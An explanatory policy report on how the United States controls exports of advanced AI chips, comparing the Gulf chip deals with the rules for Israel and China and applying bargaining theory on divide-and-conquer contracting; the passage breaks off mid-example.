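# Bilateral and collective bargaining over access to advanced AI chips and models

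## How access to advanced AI chips and models is controlled

Governments that want advanced artificial intelligence mostly have to get the hardware and the strongest models from American companies, under rules set by the US government. Since May 2025, the large buyers in the Gulf have obtained chips through bilateral deals, which are agreements between one supplier government or company and one recipient country. Countries could also negotiate as a group, or the US government could publish one set of terms for everybody. The choice affects who gains, what conditions come with the chips, and who checks that the buyer complies. It matters only where there is something to negotiate, which American export law largely determines, because a country that needs no permission has little reason to make concessions.

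### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in a neural network. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began selling its H100 chip in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) of these operations a second, and analysts still count newer chips in "H100-equivalents".

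Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a large body of data. By 2025 leading developers had used more than 10^26 operations for a single training run. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a fairly realistic rate, would take almost 8,000 years to do that many. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, connected so that they can constantly exchange results, would take about two months. Answering a single query with a finished model takes far less computation, but a popular service answers millions of people at once, so it also fills data centres. Because training and popular services both need so many chips, export rules can be based on quantity. Washington cares far more about a cluster of 100,000 chips than about a few hundred in a university laboratory.

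### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's leading chips, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. American export regulations still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. All advanced chip factories rely on American tools, so in practice the rule covers all leading-edge chips. The version for advanced computing applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

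The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip's later owners also have obligations under them.

An export licence is BIS's permission to export specific items to a specific recipient for a specific use. How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. For instance, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips in the Nvidia H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These exports still needed a licence, but applications became more likely to be approved.

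A licence exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence. BIS also vets some foreign companies in advance as "validated end-users", and exporters can ship to them without a separate licence each time. Government promises were part of chip licensing before the Gulf deals. When BIS opened the validated end-user scheme to data centres in October 2024, it wanted the host country's government to give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

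A country group is a list of destinations that the regulations treat alike. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Group D:1 lists countries that raise national-security concerns, and Group D:4 lists those that raise missile-technology concerns.

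### From the Diffusion Rule to the withdrawn draft

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to countries including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because, according to Fortune (2025), officials feared that China could obtain the chips through intermediaries. Giving chips, or remote access to them, to someone the licence does not allow is usually called diversion.

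In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three tiers. Close allies, of which Tom's Hardware counts 18, faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. Everyone else fell into a large middle tier with numerical limits, which the think tank analysis Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out:

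- A company in the middle tier could receive about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence.
- Each middle-tier country had a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. A government that signed an agreement with the United States could double it.
- Data-centre operators could exceed the ceiling if they met strict security and reporting standards.
- The big American cloud companies could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

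By the calculation above, 50,000 H100s would have let a country complete one leading-edge 2025 training run in two months if it used its whole allowance for that run. Most countries would have had more than enough chips for ordinary commerce, but the Carnegie Endowment judged that India probably would not. India, Israel and Poland all resented being placed in the middle tier.

No one ever had to comply with these limits. In May 2025, shortly before compliance was due to begin on the 15th, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and promised a simpler replacement.

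The first serious attempt at a successor surfaced ten months later, on 5 March 2026, when Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft under which exporters could need a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere, including to allies. The requirements grew with the number of chips. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient ran software that prevented anyone from linking them into a cluster. Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the American government. American export-control officials might also have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips. For installations of 200,000 or more, officials were considering also requiring the foreign country to invest in AI data centres in the United States or give security guarantees.

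The draft's thresholds can't be compared directly with the Diffusion Rule's, because Tom's Hardware gives them in GB300s, a much faster Nvidia product than the H100. An installation of 200,000 GB300s would be far larger than any the Diffusion Rule's country ceilings allowed. The bigger difference is that the Diffusion Rule rewarded security measures and never required a buyer to invest in the United States.

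The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and described them as a way of "formalizing" its approach in the Saudi and Emirati deals. Saif Khan, a national-security official under Biden, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help prevent diversion to China, but that worldwide licence requirements looked more like a way to gain leverage over allies than a security measure. His objection seems right about the investment condition, since money spent on a data centre in Texas does not stop a chip in Europe from being resold. It applies less to site visits and monitoring, which could help detect resale.

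The Commerce Department sent the draft rule to other agencies in late February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation" and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. A current official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

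### Who needs a licence now

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Diffusion Rule was still on the books, but BIS did not enforce it. The rule had absorbed a November 2023 requirement for a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself operates. Exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that it still applied. As of that date, a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence that a Malaysian-owned firm did not.

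The Malaysian-owned firm needs a licence today. The guidance is now incomplete because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new regulation, took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removes the Diffusion Rule, confirms the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

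| Where the chips are going | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries (D:5), including China, and Macau | Yes, and also for companies based there that operate elsewhere |
| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026, except for companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter reports the sale |
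| Most other countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain | No, unless the buyer has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, or the data centre will supply such companies with significant computing power |

The last exception closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent, in third countries, chips they could not buy. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

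The controls cover a list of destinations, with a control on use added, rather than the worldwide system that either administration had in mind. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, a discretion that Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, describes as wide. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion to expect consequences, which might include import restrictions or a licence requirement for their own countries. Congress may tighten the controls further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of an annual defence bill with three chip measures aimed at China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

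The bottom row of the table matters most for bargaining. Japan and Germany can buy chips on the open market without Washington's permission, while Saudi Arabia needs it. Most allies therefore have much less to negotiate over chips than the Gulf states do. They might still want to bargain over models, for which controls have developed differently, or over a promise that Washington will not add them to the list of countries that need permission.

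### Three meanings of "collective"

Proposals for a collective approach to AI access can mean quite different arrangements, with opposite effects on the buyer.

A *buyers' coalition* is a group of recipient countries that negotiate together and agree not to sign a deal alone, to keep the supplier from playing one member off against another.

*Supplier coordination* works against the buyer by limiting its alternatives. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make essential chip-making machines, have restricted sales to China alongside the United States, so a customer refused by one supplier cannot simply turn to another. BIS rewards countries that adopt matching controls with a licence exception called IEC ("implemented export controls"), which eases trade with them in items such as quantum computers and chip-making tools, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the arrangement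 depends on goodwill. The Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington restricted chips to its own allies, the Japanese and Dutch governments could be slower to cooperate on controls against China.

A *common rule* is one published set of terms for every country in a class, without country-by-country negotiation. The Diffusion Rule came close, because every middle-tier country had the same ceiling and a government could read in the regulation what it would get from an agreement. The March 2026 draft would have covered more countries but was less of a common rule, because it left the size of the investment or the content of the guarantees to be negotiated with each government. Some groupings include both suppliers and buyers of chips, such as Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

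### Outside options, surplus and externalities

Three terms from bargaining theory make it easier to see who gains from each arrangement.

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it makes no deal. A tenant with a firm offer of an equally good flat for 900 a month will not renew the current lease at 1,000.

The *surplus* from an agreement is the total gain over what the parties would have without it. Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would sell it for no less than 100, and a buyer would pay up to 160 before going to a shop instead. A sale creates a surplus of 60, and the price determines how they divide it. In general, if an agreement is worth V to two parties together, and their outside options (what each would have without it) are worth a and b, the surplus is V − a − b. If they split it evenly, the first party ends up with a + (V − a − b)/2 = (V + a − b)/2. A party therefore gains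 as much from worsening the other side's outside option as from improving its own by the same amount.

A worldwide licence requirement would matter a great deal to allies such as Japan. Japan can now buy chips at the market price without making a deal with Washington. Under the requirement, it would have to apply for a licence with no assurance of getting one, and Washington could demand something in return for restoring the access it had taken away. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described this strategy as bilateral horse-trading, in which the US limits everyone's access by default and then relaxes the limits in exchange for concessions.

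An *externality* is an effect of a deal on someone who is not party to it. A government that accepts strict security conditions in a bilateral chip deal may shift part of its smuggling problem to a country that took no part in the negotiations. After the United States put licence requirements on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls there would push it onward, perhaps to India or Latin America. Four of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia, and the fifth is Brazil. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because smugglers may have had other reasons to go there.

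## What the chip deals since May 2025 contain

The Gulf states negotiated first because they needed US permission to buy advanced chips in large numbers and had capital and energy to offer in return. The governments have published none of their agreements in full. Apart from one long US regulation about the UAE, most public information comes from fact sheets, press releases and leaks. For some deals, even the number of chips is known only from press reports.

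### The United Arab Emirates, May 2025

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May 2025, days after his administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Developers measure a data centre's size by its electrical power, which limits how many chips it can run. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build the campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and operate it with American partners. Only the big American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use its computing power.

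In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The White House tied the agreement to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework, but the UAE had already pledged that money in March, and it covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI. The matching promise is more informative because it makes Emirati spending in America depend on how much the UAE builds at home.

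The White House did not say how many chips were involved. Most commentators use the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a figure from press reports summarised in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. G42 would reportedly get a fifth of them, or 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centres on the campus would get the rest. The finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years of purchases at 500,000 a year. Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, the world's largest AI cluster at the time, had 200,000 high-end chips.

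If the reported split is right, American companies would use four-fifths of the chips located in the UAE, making the deal less of a transfer to the UAE than the total number of chips implies. But Just Security pointed out that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it out, which would make it easier for the Emirati government to take control of all the chips in a crisis. It was also unclear who could use the data centres remotely, what information Washington would receive, and what penalties it could impose for violations.

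### Saudi Arabia and the first approvals

On the same tour, Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Just Security reported that the kingdom would get access to about 1 gigawatt of AI computing power, beginning with an order of 18,000 Nvidia chips.

The May announcements did not themselves permit any exports. In October 2025 Washington was reported to have approved chips for American customers in the UAE, but AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf, found that clear public details were lacking. On 19 November, six months after the tour, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised the Emirati AI company G42 and the state-backed Saudi AI company Humain to buy the equivalent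 of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish and was still discussing with them.

The approvals were small compared with what the companies wanted. KFGO reported that the 35,000 chips were worth about $1 billion. Earlier the same day, Humain had announced that it planned to buy 600,000. Washington had therefore approved about 6 per cent of what Humain wanted, and roughly a third of what G42 was reportedly due each year. The National's *AI and energy deals take shape at Saudi-US business forum* (2025) says Saudi Arabia was expected to spend $50 billion on chips in the "near term". At the price implied by KFGO's figure, that would buy about 1.75 million chips, fifty times the number approved.

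For Saudi Arabia, the approval was part of a much larger package and coincided with a visit to Washington by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who raised the investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) also lists a memorandum of understanding on AI, a strategic defence agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighters, nearly 300 American tanks, a framework on critical minerals and a declaration that talks on civil nuclear cooperation were complete. The White House described the AI memorandum in one sentence and did not publish it with the fact sheet. Because the package includes so many items on each side, outsiders cannot tell what the kingdom gave up specifically for the chips.

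The National reported that regional experts doubted Saudi Arabia could find $1 trillion, because it was running fiscal and current-account deficits while oil prices weakened. Humain's chip plans have also moved slowly. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia to install around 27,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI), with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. That would fit within the 35,000 approved a year earlier.

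The UAE also described its own approval as part of an exchange. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025), the country's ambassador in Washington listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories as parts of the same partnership.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 the UAE obtained a US regulation specific to it, which neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar has. BIS issued it as a final rule, effective 10 July, and published it in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

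BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Exporters can send A:5 members many sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

Leaving D:4 would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for AI chips too, and any Emirati-owned company could then have bought as many as it liked. BIS prevented this by writing a separate licence requirement for the UAE, with exemptions for named recipients:

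- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive both chips and STA goods without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors cannot.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42 can receive chips, but not STA goods, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries, can receive both, and their approval has no end date.
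- Every other company still needs a licence, unless it applies to join the list and succeeds. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

The final recipient and all end users must be on the list, so an approved company cannot simply import chips for an unapproved one. Separate American controls on dangerous uses and users still apply. BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the Emirati investment company MGX, but the law firm Steptoe notes that MGX is not an approved entity.

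In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their status if they have not become American companies by April 2027. The rule does not define what would make them American, which could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority stake, or both. The legally binding note does not mention nationality and provides only that the approvals expire unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The UAE's national AI company is therefore assured of access for less than nine months, while its American competitors in Abu Dhabi have no deadline.

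The rule does not limit the number of chips. G42, which had approval for 35,000 in November 2025, can now import any quantity without a licence until April 2027, unless the unpublished 2025 framework sets a cap. The rule also does not make imports conditional on investment, although BIS presents the rule as consistent with the framework.

BIS says the UAE gets better treatment because it has been a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, has worked with the United States against Iran and its allies, and "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. BIS also cites the UAE's export controls and the American export-control officer stationed there. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

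Investment is another reason, but BIS's figure for it is doubtful. BIS values Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, whereas the White House put it at $35 billion in 2023. The larger figure probably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

### Qatar, November 2026

Qatar waited longest for an announced chip approval, which came eighteen months after its May 2025 agreement with Trump on an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for advanced AI.) Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres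 that American companies operate in the country.

The Qatari deal is the only Gulf deal for which Washington has officially stated a total, a split and an end date together. But the department did not specify which chips the total covers. The November 2025 approvals were measured in "equivalents" of one Nvidia product, so a faster chip would use up more of the allowance. If the Qatari deal counts chips regardless of speed, its value will grow as Nvidia releases faster ones before the end of 2028.

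The security terms cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department described the terms as similar to those in earlier deals in the region, but the public cannot verify this because the department has not published either set of requirements.

Qatar, Israel and the UAE signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains eight days before the announcement, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Signing may have helped Qatar get its chips, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this, because chip negotiations of this size were probably well under way by then.

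### Israel and China

Israel is getting large numbers of chips without any announced agreement between governments. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that four private companies, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs there in stages through 2030. The announcement contains no investment pledge by the Israeli state and no security terms. Israel probably didn't need an agreement with Washington to get the chips, because BIS exempts countries in groups A:5 and A:6 from the chip licence requirement, and Israel has long been in A:6.

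China has no chip agreement with Washington comparable to the Gulf deals either, but Chinese companies can apply for chips under a published rule. Under BIS's January 2026 regulation, an exporter of chips in the H200's class can get case-by-case review if it certifies, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers;
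- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment;
- the buyer will screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS decides on each licence separately, but these conditions are the same for every applicant, so the regulation is closer to a common rule than any of the Gulf arrangements are. With this regulation, Washington has published more about the conditions for selling chips to China, its main rival, than about those for selling to its Gulf partners.

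The United States does get money from the China sales. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026), Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, agreed in August 2025 to give the US Treasury 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and in December Trump allowed sales of the more capable H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Washington bargained over these payments with the sellers, not with the Chinese government.

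From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is almost three times as many chips as Qatar is allowed, though the chips are slower. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show how many chips arrived.

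### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Chips | Recipients | In return | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Official number unpublished; press reports say 500,000 a year | Reportedly one-fifth for G42, the rest for US companies | US data centres to match those in the UAE; closer security regulations; link to an earlier $1.4 trillion pledge | Unpublished |
| Saudi arrangement, May and November 2025 | Total unpublished; reportedly 1 gigawatt, with a first order of 18,000 | Unpublished | Investment pledge of $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion; AI memorandum unpublished | Unpublished |
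| Approvals of 19 November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | Unpublished |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No cap in the rule | Emirati agencies, G42, Core42, eight US companies | No payment or investment condition in the rule | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no end date for the others |
| Qatar deal, 23 November 2026 | Up to 300,000; types unpublished | 100,000 for QAI, 200,000 for US-run data centres | Security requirements, unpublished; follows a $1.2 trillion economic partnership | End of 2028 |
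| Nvidia's plan for Israel, 30 November 2026 | More than 200,000 | Four private companies | Commercial terms, unpublished | 2030 |
| China rule, January 2026 | At most half of each product's US shipments | Licensed buyers in China and Macau | Published conditions on supply, testing and security; 25 per cent of H200 revenue under a separate arrangement | No end date |

### Did later signatories get better terms?

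Qatar seems to have done better than its neighbours, judging by official approvals. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. But Qatar's total includes American-run data centres, while the Saudi and Emirati approvals were for one local company each. QAI's 100,000 is the closer equivalent, and it is still almost three times what G42 and Humain got. The 2025 figure also understates the UAE's access, because the July 2026 rule has since let G42 import chips without a numerical limit.

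The Qatari deal allows about 150,000 chips a year, compared with 500,000 under the reported UAE framework. Qatar's national company gets a third of the chips, while G42's reported share of the UAE's chips is a fifth. Qatar has about 3 million people and the UAE about 11 million, so over two years both would receive roughly one chip for every ten residents. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people, and Humain's approval comes to one chip per thousand.

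Comparing what the countries paid is harder still. Qatar's $1.2 trillion pledge divided by 300,000 chips is $4 million a chip, on top of a purchase price of around $30,000. No buyer would pay that much for permission to buy a chip, so the pledges must cover much else, such as aircraft, arms and ordinary investments that the Gulf states expect to profit from. Some of the money may never arrive.

The order of signing depends on whether a country's economic pledge or its chip approval counts as signing. Qatar announced its economic partnership before the UAE signed its AI agreement in May 2025, but received its chip deal last, with a larger allowance than the 2025 deals allowed.

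Whichever date one uses, the countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of timing. The UAE helped the United States in a war. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia was negotiating over fighter aircraft and nuclear energy as well as chips. All three are rich, but Saudi Arabia spreads its oil income over a much larger population and was running deficits. Washington may also have become more willing to export between 2025 and 2026, or Nvidia may have had more chips to sell.

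The best natural comparison is between the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, which received approvals on the same day. They got the same allowance, although their countries had very different populations and had pledged different sums, so Washington seems to have picked one cautious number for both. Eight months later, after the campaign against Iran, the UAE had its own rule and Saudi Arabia did not. This suggests military help counted for more than the size of a pledge or the date of a signature, but two countries are too few to establish it.

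### Tailored deals and private interests

Supporters see the Gulf deals as a way to turn American control over chips into lasting influence. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for working with other countries on AI. Just Security quotes supporters who say the deals brought in huge sums for AI infrastructure and tied the UAE and Saudi Arabia to American technology when they might have turned to China.

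There are also practical reasons to negotiate country by country. The Gulf states can offer capital and electricity that a poorer ally cannot, so identical terms for everyone would forgo some of those gains. Tailored terms can also help with security. The July 2026 rule let Washington approve G42 while keeping the licence requirement for lesser-known Emirati companies that might resell chips. The Diffusion Rule's country ceilings could not have distinguished between companies as precisely. But a published list of approved companies could do so for many countries at once, so these are better reasons for detailed terms than for secret ones.

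Just Security reports that some critics object to the strategy itself, arguing that the deals move critical infrastructure to authoritarian states and replace data centres that companies would otherwise build in America. The UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones addresses the second objection, at least if the UAE keeps the promise and would not have made the same investments anyway.

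A more serious charge is that the deals mix public policy with private gain. Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of international political economy, applies the term "transactional bundling" to the chip deals. The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon use the term for opaque packages that combine diplomatic concessions, investment pledges and financial arrangements benefiting the president's circle. In their view, the private benefits are the purpose of such deals rather than a side payment.

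Her main example is the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. In May 2025 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered the agreement to ease chip restrictions on G42. Around the same time, MGX bought $2 billion of a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, from World Liberty Financial, whose co-founders include Trump, Witkoff and several of their sons. A stablecoin's issuer typically invests the buyer's money and keeps the interest, so $2 billion might earn it $80 million a year at 4 per cent.

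These facts establish a serious conflict of interest, because the same Emirati official stood to gain from the chip decision and chaired the company that paid a business of the American president and his negotiator. They do not prove that the payment bought the decision, since Washington also had strategic reasons to favour the UAE and approved chips for Humain in the same announcement as for G42. The question of whether it did became more pressing in July 2026, a month after Bauerle Danzman's essay, when BIS published a rule promising favourable treatment to only one unlisted company, MGX, without explaining why.

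American companies have also competed for favourable terms. According to Just Security, Musk reportedly opposed the 2025 UAE deal because he thought it favoured OpenAI over his own company, xAI. Both companies are on the July 2026 list, but their rival Anthropic, which had publicly supported the Diffusion Rule, is not and would have to apply. BIS did not publish its criteria for choosing the eight companies, so Anthropic could have been left out for political reasons or merely because it had no plans to import chips into the UAE.

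Bauerle Danzman also warns that this practice is spreading to close allies. She says that South Korea, which was in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, now faces demands to invest in American data centres, and that Commerce officials cite the Gulf deals as a model. The demands resemble those in the draft rule that the department withdrew in March 2026. As with Japan, Washington could make Seoul's access conditional on investment only by first requiring a licence or credibly threatening to.

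## How negotiating one country at a time changes the terms

The Gulf deals are too few, and the Gulf states too different from one another, to show whether a country gains or loses by negotiating alone. Economists have modelled the same situation for other goods, from patents to company shares, and have looked for its effects in bilateral treaties. In most of these models, the answer depends on whether a deal with one country makes the countries that have not signed better or worse off.

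### A single negotiation

The usual starting point is an even split of the surplus, which the mathematician John Nash justified in 1950. He argued that reasonable bargainers will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If an agreement is worth V, the outside options are worth a and b, and the first party gets x, that product is (x − a)(V − x − b), which is largest when the two gains are equal.

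In practice, one side often gets more than half, so economists add a bargaining weight, α, between 0 and 1. The first party then gets

a + α(V − a − b).

If a chip deal is worth 12 to a supplier and a country together, and without it the country would have 2 and the supplier nothing, the surplus is 10. With an even split of the surplus, the country gets 2 + 5 = 7. If the supplier can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the country's share of the surplus, α, is 0 and it gets only 2, just enough for it to sign.

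Bargaining ability can greatly affect the price a buyer pays. Münster and Reisinger (2021), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, cite research on medical devices in which hospitals' bargaining ability accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation in the prices they paid.

The formula treats the outside option as fixed. When a supplier negotiates with several countries, each country's outside option may depend on what the others do, and the supplier can influence those outside options through its offers.

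### Three countries and one supplier

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, built a general model of one "principal" who offers contracts to several "agents", each of whom cares about the others' contracts as well as his own. The model covers corporate takeovers, debt restructuring, exclusive sales contracts and even the sale of a nuclear weapon to one of several rival nations. If the supplier makes public take-it-or-leave-it offers and everyone accepts, its profit is

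total value of all the deals − the sum of what each agent would get by refusing alone.

A supplier can therefore profit by making its deals more valuable or by making refusal worse for the buyer. The second method is just as profitable, even though it creates no value.

In a simple example of exclusive dealing, one of the applications, a single chip supplier offers each of three countries an exclusive contract. A rival supplier might enter the market, which would be worth 8 to each country that hasn't signed. The rival needs customers, so its chance of entering is 75 per cent if all three countries are unsigned, 50 per cent if two are, and 25 per cent if only one is. An unsigned country's outside option is therefore worth 6, 4 or 2 respectively. Each signed deal is worth 12 to the supplier and the country together, and the supplier earns nothing from a country that refuses.

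If the three countries negotiate jointly and sign together or not at all, a refusal leaves them all without a deal and with 6 each. So they can demand 18 in total, and the supplier keeps the other 18.

A supplier that approaches the three countries separately can make divide-and-conquer offers. It offers the first country 6, or slightly more. The country could never get more than that by refusing, so it signs without having to guess what the others will do. The second country then knows that at most two countries will be unsigned, so it accepts 4. The third would be the only unsigned country if it refused, so it accepts 2. The countries get 12 in total and the supplier gets 24.

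The supplier does better still if each country expects the other two to sign. A country that refused would then expect to be the only one left out, so each accepts an offer of 2. The countries get 6 in total and the supplier gets 30, even though it treats all three alike. This result depends on the countries' pessimism, because a country that expected the others to refuse would expect to get 6 by refusing too, and would reject 2.

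Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens when a supplier cannot count on favourable expectations, or cannot offer different contracts to different agents. In the example, a supplier under both restrictions has to offer every country 6, because the countries would be better off if they all refused any lower offer. They get 18 in total, as much as they would by negotiating jointly. Uniform terms can therefore protect buyers as well as a coalition can, provided that the buyers would really refuse bad terms.

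When agents differ, the supplier also has to choose whom to pay well. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* shows that for a large class of such games the supplier should start with the agents who have the lowest "weights", which roughly measure how much an agent has at stake in the others' choices. The supplier has to compensate the first agent fully for signing alone, and this costs least when that agent cares little about what the others do. The agents with the most to lose from isolation come last, because by then refusing to sign would actually isolate them.

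### Why later countries can do much worse

Countries might hope to escape this problem by coordinating better or thinking further ahead. *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) tests this idea in a model that shares the example's crucial assumption that an agent's outside option improves with the number of agents who have not yet signed. The model rules out coordination failure, so the supplier cannot profit merely because agents expect the worst of each other.

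The supplier still wins. When it can approach each agent only once, the model has a single equilibrium with two phases. The supplier first offers some agents good but varying terms, all at the same time. It then approaches the remaining agents one at a time, and its offers drop abruptly to nearly the lowest of all the outside options.

A variant of the example shows how such a drop can come about. Let each deal be worth only 4.5, less than the 6 that every country has when nobody signs, and work backwards:

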